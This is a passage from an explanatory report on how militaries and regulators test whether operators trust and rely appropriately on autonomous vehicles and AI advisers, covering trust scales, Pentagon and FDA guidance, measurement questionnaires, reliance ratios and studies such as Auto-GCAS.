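| 3 | Tester | Performance is acceptable and understandable |
| 4 | Tester | The same across several task conditions, including some that could cause errors |
| 5 | Operator | Performance is acceptable and understandable in a simulated environment |
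| 6 | Operator | The same in a relevant environment |
| 7 | Operator | The same in an operational environment |
| 8 | Operator | The same across several task conditions, including some known to cause errors |
| 9 | The community of operators | Universal acceptance and understanding across such conditions |

Hobbs and colleagues want developers to consider operators' views from the start of design, but a system can reach level 4 on the judgement of designers and testers. It cannot go beyond level 5 without direct evaluation with operators. The boundary is slightly unclear, because level 5 already refers to what an operator finds acceptable in simulation. In practice, the rule seems to be that engineers and testers cannot substitute for operators once a system leaves the simulator.

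Hobbs and colleagues compare the trust level with the readiness of the autonomy, because a high trust level does not show that the trust is deserved. Even together, the two scales cannot show whether an individual operator relies on the system when appropriate, so testing that requires other measures.

The order of the trust levels is questionable. At level 4, testers encounter conditions that could cause errors, but the definitions do not require operators to encounter them until level 8, after they have judged the system in an operational environment. A truck crew could therefore form its mental model only in good conditions, as the crew at the foot of the pass did. The readiness scale partly makes up for this. Its level 6 requires tests with abnormal inputs and an interface that lets operators understand the results as they come in. Its level 8 requires tests to confirm that operations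 teams understand the autonomy well enough to direct it. A programme could also show operators the failures earlier, in the simulator, where failures do the least harm.

Hobbs and colleagues offer the levels as a proposal and expect further research to refine them. The software description at level 7 of the readiness scale repeats the one for level 3, with "early prototypes", presumably by mistake. Level 9 of the trust scale seems too strict if "universally accepted" is taken literally, since a single operator who rejected a system could prevent it from reaching that level.

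### What the Pentagon's guides advise

The 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems is mainly for independent government testers, and the Department of Defense states in it that it is not a directive. It describes 13 specific challenges, one of which is human-autonomy teaming, and matches them to methods of testing. Besides surrogate platforms, these methods include:

- measures of how well people and an autonomous system perform as a team
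- failure path testing, which examines how the system behaves when something goes wrong
- cognitive instrumentation, which means recording what the software perceived and decided as well as how the vehicle moved
- testing after the military has accepted the system.

Cognitive instrumentation is especially useful in trials with operators. If the truck stops and the crew takes over, the test team can use a record of what the software perceived to tell whether the crew corrected a mistake or interrupted a sensible response to an obstacle that only the truck had detected. The truck's movements alone would not show this. The team can also explain to the crew afterwards which of the two happened.

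The department acknowledges that its models and measures for human-autonomy teaming "are not yet comprehensive or mature", so a test team that follows the guidebook closely may still have to invent some of its own measures. The guidebook covers military systems that act physically, such as the truck, but not decision aids that only advise people. It would not cover an officer's route-planning software, for example, even though an officer can rely on bad advice just as a driver can rely on a bad autopilot.

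The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is responsible for guidance and best practices on testing AI, published a separate guide in April 2024 on testing how people use AI. Like the guidebook, it offers advice that programmes do not have to follow.

### What the rules require

US law includes typical military users in its definition of operational testing, so a demonstration by the manufacturer's engineers does not count.

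The department's manual of December 2024 adds binding procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Each programme's overall test plan must include a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming. For systems on the Pentagon's oversight list, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation must approve any exception. The manual does not set a number of operators or a pass mark for the human-machine items, so two agencies could run very different tests and both comply. It also does not prescribe mock-ups or early contact with operators, because it concerns operational testing.

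The Department of Defense focused the manual on supervised learning, in which developers train software on labelled examples, because test procedures are most mature in that area. The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. It would therefore not cover the satellite docking software in the example from Hobbs and colleagues, which uses reinforcement learning, or a truck that used a language model to interpret its crew's orders. Operators may find the behaviour of such systems among the hardest to predict. The department says it will update the manual when test procedures for generative AI and reinforcement learning mature.

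Weapons are also subject to the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including armed vehicles with people aboard, but not unarmed supply trucks. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also calls for realistic developmental and operational testing, and for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive does not specify how test teams should measure that understanding.

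The text is under revision. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions. People often confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and a weapon's category can affect which reviews it needs. Annual reviews could keep the rules closer to the technology, but the rules might then change during a development programme that takes several years.

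The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives medical device makers more detailed guidance in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016). It recommends that manufacturers identify critical tasks, where a mistake could cause serious harm, and watch representative users perform them under realistic conditions with an interface that represents the final design. It also recommends giving participants the same training that real users will receive and investigating every serious error or near miss. The guidance is formally nonbinding, but separate regulations require manufacturers to validate their designs.

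The FDA also suggests testing at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. If a display misleads one user in ten, a test with 15 participants has about a 79% chance of including someone it misleads. For a problem that affects one user in a hundred, the chance is about 14%. A test of this size can therefore find common problems before a device goes on sale, but cannot rule out rare ones.

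Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The article does not require a trial with these people, but without one a provider would find it hard to show that they can oversee the system. The Act excludes systems for purely military use.

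As passed in 2024, the Act would have applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and until August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

### Who checks the military's tests

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, gives guidance to the services' test agencies and oversees their testing of major systems. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate redundant functions and any that the law does not require. He limited its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and argued that the change would help deliver weapons faster and save more than $300 million a year.

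The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 programmes on its list in 2025. Officers who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A halt to a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. The officers warned that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings.

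These officers have an interest in the size of their office, and they were describing a risk rather than a known failure. But their concern is plausible for tests with operators. An overseer new to air defence may accept a test in which the crew never faces a mix of friendly aircraft and missiles, while one who knows the field can ask why it was left out. The services would still have to follow the manual, but with less outside scrutiny of how they did so.

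The officers also worried that the services might avoid some operational testing by using the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and for equipment that is nearly ready for use. Autonomous systems are obvious candidates for a fast route because their software changes quickly. As of June 2026, the test office was analysing its workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress.

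Congress may give the office more to do. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes committee text that would make the office responsible for ensuring that the autonomous weapons it covers work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. The text would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could give test teams real incidents to recreate with operators. But the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds.

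## How can a test show whether operators' reliance is appropriate?

To judge whether an operator relied on a system appropriately, a test team has to know whether the operator relied on it and whether that was the better choice at the time. The team can learn the first from a log of how often a crew let its truck drive itself, but it needs other evidence, such as the truck's success rates, for the second.

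### Behaviour, questionnaires and interviews

Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can measure it most directly by recording whether operators accept advice, hand a task to the system, choose a higher or lower level of automation, or take back control. These records rarely show the reason, because the same decision to rely can come from high or low trust, as *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) adds that people may rely on a system out of boredom. The reason matters because it determines the remedy. If a crew leaves the autonomy on through a forest because it wrongly believes that the truck drives well among trees, it needs to learn how the truck performs there. If the crew doubts the truck but is too busy with the radio to drive, someone else needs to handle the radio.

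Questionnaires are quick and let a team compare crews and systems on one scale, but they depend on memory, and some mix questions about trust with questions about what the person intends to do. Their link to behaviour varies a great deal. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who rated their reliance on an AI system higher followed its advice more often, but the ratings accounted for only 18% of the variation. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites some studies in which ratings and behaviour were closely related and others in which they diverged.

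Even if trust ratings perfectly predicted operators' behaviour, they would not show whether the operators' reliance was appropriate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that a person may express high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them, including when both are wrong.

Interviews can bring out reasons that logs and rating scales would not, such as a driver's worry that taking over would split the convoy. But people may come up with a sensible reason afterwards for something they did out of habit. A private may also be reluctant to contradict a sergeant in a group discussion. Interviews are better for explaining a decision than for counting how often crews make it.

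*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) also includes physiological measures, such as heart rate and brain activity. These usually need special equipment, according to *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*. Tracking where operators look is probably the most useful of them in a field test, because it helps show whether a crew that did not touch the controls was watching the road.

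Logs, ratings and interviews are much more useful when they all concern the same event. Suppose a truck brakes on a forest track for no visible reason and the driver takes over. The software log shows that it had detected a thin cable across the track. The driver rates the truck lower after the run than before it. In an interview that evening, while watching the video, the driver explains that the display did not show where the obstacle was and the track looked clear. The team now knows that the takeover was a mistake, that the driver lost trust in the truck although it was right to brake, and that engineers should change the display. The team could not have connected these facts if it had interviewed one crew, surveyed another and taken the logs from a third.

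The timing of measurement also matters, because trust changes as people use a system. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023) describes measuring trust before and after use, and repeatedly during it. If a crew fills in only one questionnaire, at the end of a three-week exercise, the test team cannot tell which event shaped the answers.

### The Trust of Automated Systems Test

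The best-known questionnaire from the US defence testing community is the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, developed it. Respondents rate nine statements, and scores run from 1 (least trust) to 7 (most trust).

Four statements concern understanding. Respondents rate how well they understand what the system should do, its limitations, its capabilities and how it carries out tasks. The other five concern performance:

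- whether the system helps them achieve their goals
- whether it performs consistently
- whether it performs the way it should
- whether they feel comfortable relying on its information
- whether its responses rarely surprise them.

Wojton, Porter and colleagues published the scale in 2020 after trying it on separate military-affiliated and civilian samples. In both samples, the answers fell into the two expected groups, understanding and performance. Scores on each group also predicted scores on related concepts, as they should if the scale measures trust. These results are reasonable evidence that the questions belong together, but weaker evidence about what operators will do with a real system.

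Porter and Fealing later tested that with 294 people recruited online. Participants sorted boxes that held either live cartridges or empty casings, and could leave the sorting to a simulated assistant called Helper. Helper was right 90% of the time for half of the participants and 60% of the time for the rest. After a round of single boxes, participants faced up to 15 blocks of four boxes. Before each block, they chose whether to sort it themselves or hand it to Helper. The penalty for each mistake ranged from 1 to 100 points. On average, 56% sorted by hand at the lowest penalty and about two-thirds at the highest. Participants' final TOAST scores had almost no correlation (r = −0.03) with how steeply their choices changed as the penalty rose.

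The slope measures only how sensitive a person was to the stakes, though Porter and Fealing treat this result as a failure to link TOAST with reliance. Someone who always used Helper and someone who never did would both have a slope of zero. Correlating TOAST scores with how often each person used Helper would have been a more direct test. The participants were also online workers earning one or two dollars, and 120 of the 419 who started dropped out. Porter and Fealing suggest that the random order of the penalties may also have affected people's choices.

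The same experiment gives mixed evidence on whether TOAST scores follow a system's performance. Scores fell after people had used the 60% Helper on single boxes and stayed about level with the 90% Helper, which is what a good measure should show. After the blocks of four boxes, however, scores fell by similar amounts in both groups, even though the 90% Helper was as accurate as before. People may have disliked having to commit to four boxes at a time.

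In an April 2022 presentation, also titled *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing recommended TOAST for any person using any system, including to predict misuse and disuse. The experiment they reported in July does not support using it to predict either. TOAST is still a short and convenient way to find out how operators see a system.

The scale's understanding statements record whether operators think they understand the system, and a crew can be confident but wrong. A test team can check by showing the crew a few situations, asking what the truck will do in each, and comparing the answers with what the truck does. The scale also gives a single score for the whole system, so a 6 from the crew at the foot of the mountain pass might apply only to flat ground. Asking for separate ratings of flat ground and mountains would show whether the crew distinguishes between them.

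### Measures from the Center for Calibrated Trust

In 2023 the Pentagon established the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop ways of checking whether AI systems deserve trust and whether people trust them the right amount. An Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey took on measuring soldiers' trust in armed autonomous systems. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the laboratory wanted its own questionnaire because existing ones were too general for weapons in battle. Researchers had also validated the existing questionnaires mostly on civilians or on young military personnel with little experience of soldiers' operations.

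The laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a table-top war game with 13 soldiers to live-fire trials of a drone and an armed four-legged robot. With advice from experienced soldiers at West Point, researchers wrote questions about whether a soldier would prefer the AI or a human "battle buddy" for tasks such as covering a flank or avoiding friendly fire. They also ran focus groups, fixed cameras to operators' uniforms and attached audio recorders to commanders.

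The force-on-force exercise came closest to linking different kinds of evidence to the same events. Over three weeks, 11 members of a platoon learned to operate an armed drone and used it in simulated combat. They completed trust questionnaires before training, after training, after the platoon's missions and after larger missions with the whole company. Researchers accompanied them with cameras, so if a soldier's rating dropped between two questionnaires, they could look through the recordings from that period for an explanation.

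Field events gave the researchers little control over what soldiers experienced. One live-fire exercise ended when all three drones had broken, and only four of six soldiers completed a round of practice because the robot malfunctioned. The laboratory therefore also built a virtual environment with terrain and scenarios from the war game and errors that people and machines had made there and in the field. Researchers had 26 soldiers use a simulated drone and robot in this environment and measured their performance and their reliance on the equipment. Such a simulator can present the same failure to every soldier, which a field exercise cannot.

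The questionnaire does not yet provide a validated score. The laboratory ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people answer in similar ways. Three of the groups made sense, covering how well the device follows the mission plan, how dangerous it seems and how it compares with a soldier. The fourth contained favourable statements about trust but ran in the opposite direction. Mezzacappa and colleagues conclude that this version may not clearly measure trust, and blame some confusing questions, including ones that asked two things at once. In 2025 the laboratory was still collecting and analysing data. So far, CaTE's main contribution is a way of gathering evidence from soldiers around real equipment.

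### Two ratios for systems that give advice

When a system only advises, researchers can count good and bad decisions case by case. In an invented example, an officer judges whether each of 100 road segments is passable, then sees a recommendation from route-planning software, and then gives a final answer.

| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 40 | Switched to the advice in 30 |
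| Correct | Wrong | 20 | Held firm in 8 |
| Correct | Correct | 32 | Unchanged |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Unchanged |

Two simple fractions describe how much the officer relied on the software. The agreement fraction, defined in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), is the share of final answers that match the advice, here 82 of 100. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person moved to the advice, here 42 of 60. Neither shows whether the officer was right to agree or switch. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) also distinguishes describing reliance from judging whether it is appropriate.

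A common improvement is to count correct and wrong advice separately. The officer ended up agreeing with 62 of 72 correct recommendations, or 86%, which looks impressive. But in 32 of those 62 cases the officer already had the right answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore leave out cases of initial agreement, because nobody can tell whether the person was relying on the advice or on their own judgement. They define two ratios for the rest:

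- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person switched. Here it is 30 of 40, or 0.75.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct first answer and wrong advice in which the person held firm. Here it is 8 of 20, or 0.40.

The officer is fairly good at accepting help and poor at resisting bad advice. Whether this is good enough depends on the alternatives. The officer would have been right in 52 cases alone and was right in 70 with the software, but following every recommendation would have given 72. Compared with following every recommendation, the officer gained 8 cases by rejecting wrong advice and lost 10 by rejecting correct advice.

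Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, so this officer would fall short. The officer would have met the standard by holding firm in 11 of the 20 cases instead of 8. The standard is demanding, and a commander might reasonably be satisfied with an improvement from 52 to 70.

A team should report both ratios, because a combined score can improve while a dangerous weakness remains. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI system's advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People still overrode wrong advice only about 40% of the time. The ratios can also move in opposite directions. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Those who trusted the AI more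 were better at switching to correct advice but worse at resisting wrong advice. Raising the officer's trust alone would probably have a similar effect.

Giving a first answer changes the task, because the officer has thought about the road before seeing the advice. This may make people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also more likely to keep a wrong first answer. In air defence there may be no time for a first answer. Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the first answer from how people handle similar cases without advice, although that would also be an approximation.

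Operators also cannot spot some errors. If the software's mistakes follow no pattern, the best policy is to always follow it if it is more accurate than the operator on average, and never follow it if it is less accurate. An officer who always followed more accurate software would score 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance. More training would not raise the 0, because it would reflect the software's errors.

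The results also depend on how much of the advice in the test is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues used software that was right about 86% of the time, but chose reviews so that half of its advice was wrong, to have enough wrong advice to study. A test team can do the same, but it will overstate the value of scepticism unless it weights the results by how often wrong advice occurs in service.

Leaving out cases of initial agreement also hides the 8 cases in which the officer and the software were both wrong. These may be the most dangerous, because no disagreement prompts anyone to check. Test reports should list them separately.

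Researchers have not settled on one approach. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 counted reliance on correct and wrong advice without separating out cases where the person already agreed with the advice, and 10 used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two examined whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the final decision, a method that keeps all the cases. Twenty of the studies used lay people, so any of these measures has had little use with professional operators.

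### When the system acts

A crew supervising a self-driving truck mainly decides whether to delegate the driving, and doesn't give an initial answer that the test team could compare with advice. To judge the crew's decision, the team needs to know how well the truck and the crew each drive under different conditions.

Suppose crews make 100 trips on open ground and 100 in forest. The truck's driving software succeeds on 95% of trips in the open and 60% in forest, while crews driving by hand succeed on 80% in both. Crews can choose whether to let the software drive, and they do so on 90% of trips in the open and 85% in forest.

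| | Open ground | Forest | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software succeeds | 95% | 60% | 77.5% |
| Manual driving succeeds | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Crews delegate | 90% | 85% | 87.5% |
| Resulting success | 93.5% | 63% | 78.25% |
| Success if crews always made the better choice | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

Delegation raises the crews' success rate by 13.5 percentage points on open ground and lowers it by 17 in forest. The column for all trips combines the two, so it shows only that crews use the autonomy a lot and do nearly as well as they would by hand. The software's success rate is 35 points lower in forest than on open ground, but crews delegate only 5 points less often there. In Lee and See's terms, the crews' reliance has poor resolution. If they had delegated 87.5% of trips on both kinds of terrain, they would have succeeded on 77.8%, so varying their delegation by terrain gained them less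 than half a point.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates the loss from relying too much or too little from the loss from failing to tell situations apart. One way to apply this idea is to hold the number of delegated trips at 175 and find the best way to allocate them. Delegating all the open trips and 75 of the forest ones would have produced 160 successes. The crews averaged 156.5, and the best possible choices without that limit would have produced 175. By this count, 15 of the 18.5 lost successes come from delegating too often and 3.5 from delegating the wrong trips.

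The improvement comes from delegating less in forest, not just from delegating less overall, so the crews have to learn the difference between terrains. If they delegated half of their trips in each terrain, they would have 157.5 successes, only one more than before.

The success rates in the table need to come from runs in which the team decides who drives, because free play can make the software look better than it is. Crews may also notice something that the team has not recorded. For example, if the software does well on dry forest tracks and badly on muddy ones, and the crews delegate only on the dry ones, their choices would be much better than they appear from the table. An interview might be the quickest way to discover this.

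The team should also judge each choice by what the crew could have known at the time. Delegating a trip through forest was a poor choice even if the trip ended well, and a failure on open ground does not show that the crew was wrong to delegate.

So far, every failure has counted equally. If some failures do more harm than others, a crew should delegate when the software's chance of failure multiplied by the harm from that failure is lower than the same product for manual driving. On open ground, the software fails on 5 trips in 100 and the crew on 20, so delegation is better unless a software failure does more than four times as much harm as a manual one. That might be the case if the software typically fails by hitting a civilian car and the crew by arriving late. In forest, the software fails on 40 trips in 100 and the crew on 20, so delegation is better only if a manual failure does more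 than twice as much harm as a software one. That could be the case on a mined road if the truck can drive itself with nobody in the cab.

Commanders and testers need to agree on these costs before the test. If they wait until they have seen the results, they can choose costs that make almost any crew's reliance look appropriate.

### When operators have no choice

To collect as much data as possible on its trucks, a programme may order crews to keep the autonomy on. The crews then delegate 100% of trips, both in the open and in forest, but this shows only that they followed the order, which some may have thought foolish. Banning the autonomy in forest would be equally uninformative. Such a test can still show how well the truck drives, and crews can still rate the truck, but it cannot measure reliance, because reliance in this sense requires crews to decide for themselves whether to use the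 autonomy.

The simplest fix is to let operators choose whether to use the system. Porter and Fealing's experiment did this on a small scale, letting participants choose between Helper and manual sorting before every block. In a field test, a crew could receive a delivery mission and decide before each leg whether to drive themselves or let the system drive. The test team would record the terrain, the weather, the choice and what the crew had been told.

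The manual alternative has to be realistic. If driving by hand means missing the deadline or spending 14 hours at the wheel, the crew hardly has a choice. If driving by hand has no drawbacks, the crew may have no reason to try the autonomy. Porter and Fealing added a one-second delay when people sorted single boxes by hand, to give them a reason to use Helper. Crews also need to believe that either choice is acceptable, which will be difficult if a senior officer has just told them how important the programme is. It would help to score them on whether the supplies arrive, not on how much they use the autonomy.

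When use is optional, as in other free play, crews may delegate very few trips in forest. A team can therefore use assigned runs to measure how well the truck and the crews each drive, and optional runs to measure how the crews choose between driving and delegating.

Even when safety or tactics require the autonomy to stay on, the crew still decides when to take over. Suppose the test team secretly plants 20 failures and the crew takes over in time in 14 of them (70%). On 200 ordinary stretches of road, the crew takes over unnecessarily 10 times (5%). Together, the two rates show how well the crew separates trouble from normal driving. Both are needed because a crew that took over constantly would have a high rate on the planted failures but would also take over unnecessarily on many ordinary stretches.

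Takeovers are harder to interpret when the testers have not planted a failure, because once the driver takes the wheel, nobody sees what the truck would have done. The software's record or a replay in a simulator can help. A lack of takeovers is also ambiguous, since the crew may have been watching and satisfied, or may have been asleep. Video and eye tracking can help distinguish the two.

In service, some units may have standing orders to use the autonomy, so their crews will have little to decide. The commander who chooses which trucks go where is then the person relying on the system. A test can check whether commanders' reliance is appropriate by giving them a set of missions over different terrain, asking which they would run under autonomous control, and comparing their answers with the success rates from the assigned runs.

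## How does hands-on experience change trust and use?

Operators learn about a system each time they use it, and their trust in it and the way they use it change over time. Experimenters study these changes by making a system fail at chosen moments, so they can separate the effect of a failure from other influences. Researchers who follow pilots, soldiers or programmers at work cannot control events in this way. Their findings are closer to real operations but weaker evidence about causes.

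### Experiments in a simulated milk plant

Much of the early laboratory work used a simulated plant for pasteurising milk, which Jieun Lee (2020) rebuilt for *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. Raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk heated to between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius counts as finished product. Hotter milk burns and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the vat. Participants try to produce as much pasteurised milk as they can, and choose whether to set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller.

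Lee and Moray (1992) had participants run such a plant for 60 trials over three days, with the first ten for training, and rate their trust after every trial. On trials 26 and 40, a pump did not respond accurately. Trust rose mildly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each fault, as Yang, Schemanske and Searle describe in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021).

Lee and Moray modelled trust on each trial using trust on the previous trial, the plant's output, and whether a fault had occurred. Because trust carries over between trials in this model, one fault affects several later ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator's trust normally sits at 8 out of 10, that a fault lowers it by 3, and that 70% of any shortfall carries over to the next trial. Trust would be 5 on the faulty trial, then 5.9, 6.5 and 7.0 on the next three. A team that asked for a rating only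 on the last of these trials would miss most of the drop.

In this simple version trust eventually returns to 8, but experimental results are mixed on whether it recovers fully in practice. According to Jieun Lee, participants in the 1992 experiment regained some trust even when a fault continued, but never all of it. In several later driving studies trust recovered completely. One used a simulated car that sometimes requested that the driver take over, and these requests lowered trust only briefly. People may forgive such requests more easily than a pump that malfunctions without warning, because the requests alert them to the car's limits.

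Lee and Moray (1994) found that operators tended to use automation when they trusted it more than their own manual control. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) combined trust, self-confidence and stable individual differences in one model, which accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the plant's three automatic controllers. Hands-on experience can therefore change use by changing either operators' trust in the automation or their confidence in manual control. For example, a truck driver who has spent a month practising on forest tracks by hand may use the autonomy less, even if the driver's opinion of the truck has not changed.

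Muir and Moray (1996) used the plant to study what trust is based on at different stages. They expected people to judge first whether the machine's actions were predictable, then whether the machine as a whole was dependable, and only later to develop faith that it would cope with new situations. They found the opposite order, with faith the best predictor of trust at the start. The finding became influential but has not held up well. When Jieun Lee repeated the experiment with 12 male students, dependability was generally the best predictor throughout. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the study and classes it as failed. Lee's students also used automatic control more than the original participants had, perhaps because they grew up with more of it. A test team would be unwise to plan training around the idea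 that faith comes first.

### How much one success or failure counts

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of single events on trust in more detail. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then, on each of 40 trials, tried to identify which of two pictures they had seen before. They gave a first answer, saw a computer's recommendation, and gave a final answer. They then learned whether the final answer was correct and rated their trust in the computer from 0 to 100. The computer was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

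| First answer | Computer's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Correct | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Correct | Correct | Correct | +1.2 |
| Correct | Wrong | Correct | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Correct | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

On a simple average of these rows, wrong advice lowered trust by about 4.3 points and correct advice raised it by about 1.6. One failure therefore undid nearly three successes, and trust would rise on balance only if the computer were right more than about 73% of the time.

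Despite this asymmetry, people with a more reliable computer trusted it more. Average trust after the last trial was 57 in the 70% group, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group. A single success or failure had a similar effect on trust in all three groups, but people with a less reliable computer saw more failures.

The table also shows two ways in which trust depended on something other than the computer's accuracy. Correct advice increased trust more when the person's own first answer had been wrong. Wrong advice reduced trust less when the person ignored it and got the right answer, although the computer had made the same mistake. A truck crew might likewise lose less trust after a swerve towards a ditch if the driver corrected it in time, even though another driver might not.

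Yang and colleagues assigned the computer's reliability, so their study provides experimental evidence of its effect on final trust. They could not assign the combinations in the table, because these depended partly on each person's memory. The task was also easy and harmless, and most participants finished its 40 trials in about nine minutes.

### A system that takes the controls from fighter pilots

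The best-documented case from real operations is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS. It is meant to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, for example after losing all sense of direction or blacking out in a hard turn. Earlier systems only gave warnings, which are useless to an unconscious pilot. Auto-GCAS takes control, rolls the aircraft level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and gives control back. Pilots can switch it off, so relying on it means leaving it on.

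ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation for air safety investigators, describes fierce resistance to the system among pilots, despite its potential to save lives. Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, report that some people in the Air Force believed good pilots did not have such crashes and so would not need the system.

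The developers of Auto-GCAS wanted it first to do no harm, second to stay out of the pilot's way, and only third to prevent collisions. To find out what "out of the way" meant, they had pilots fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up when waiting any longer became uncomfortable. As Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, the pilots then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The flights led to a rule that Auto-GCAS acts when the aircraft has only 1.5 seconds left to avoid the ground, by which time a pilot who was awake and aware would already have pulled up. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move towards each other as that moment approaches, so the pilot can see an intervention coming.

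Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had each flown with the system at least once. Half had worked with it for two and a half years or more. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests, the arrowheads, and a recovery manoeuvre that matched what they had learned to do themselves. Seeing the system in action appeared to matter a good deal.

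Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that respect for the engineers and managers behind Auto-GCAS had increased their trust in it before they flew with it. They also said they would more readily trust a new technology if another pilot presented it. The study included only fifteen people, all involved in the programme, which is too few to show how much flying with the system added to their trust, or whether those who had known it longest trusted it most. Several of the researchers also worked for organisations that had developed or tested the system.

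Auto-GCAS entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. For *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational pilots during the study's first year. They found that the pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. The pilots' trust developed from a healthy scepticism, and reports of lives saved strengthened it. They tended to blame faults on hardware, which is reasonable when the hardware is at fault but could also keep trust high when the evidence should lower it. Activations did not harm the system's reputation, which the researchers had not expected. The 1.5-second rule probably helped, because it gave pilots few occasions to feel needlessly interrupted.

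In a survey of 142 operational pilots, only about 12% reported ever experiencing an activation of the system. *Examination of Factors Related to Pilot Acceptance Behaviors*, which uses a survey of the same size, reports only a medium-sized relationship between how easy pilots found the system to use and how useful they thought it was. Something else must also have persuaded them that it was useful.

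From long experience with Auto-GCAS, a pilot learns mainly that the system doesn't activate when it isn't needed. Uneventful flights provide almost no evidence that it will pull up when the pilot is unconscious. One or two activations would be too few to show how reliably it does so, so pilots have to depend on other people's experience. Air Combat Command reports that the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure in the Air Force's tests. If conditions in service matched those in the tests, that record would put the failure rate below about 0.2% with 95% confidence.

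Stories of rescues are the other kind of second-hand evidence. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. A rescued pilot is persuasive because they are a peer and would probably have died without the system. The interviews support the idea that such stories raise trust, but the stories spread while pilots were also gaining flying time and hearing about the system from colleagues. The size of the effect is unknown because nobody controlled which squadrons heard about the rescues.

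### Soldiers who preferred to do it by hand

In a 2020 Army exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, soldiers from one platoon operated armed robotic combat vehicles from inside a crewed armoured vehicle. They trained in simulation and then on the vehicles before firing live ammunition. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) compared the crews' gunnery scores with questionnaires and with discussions after the runs.

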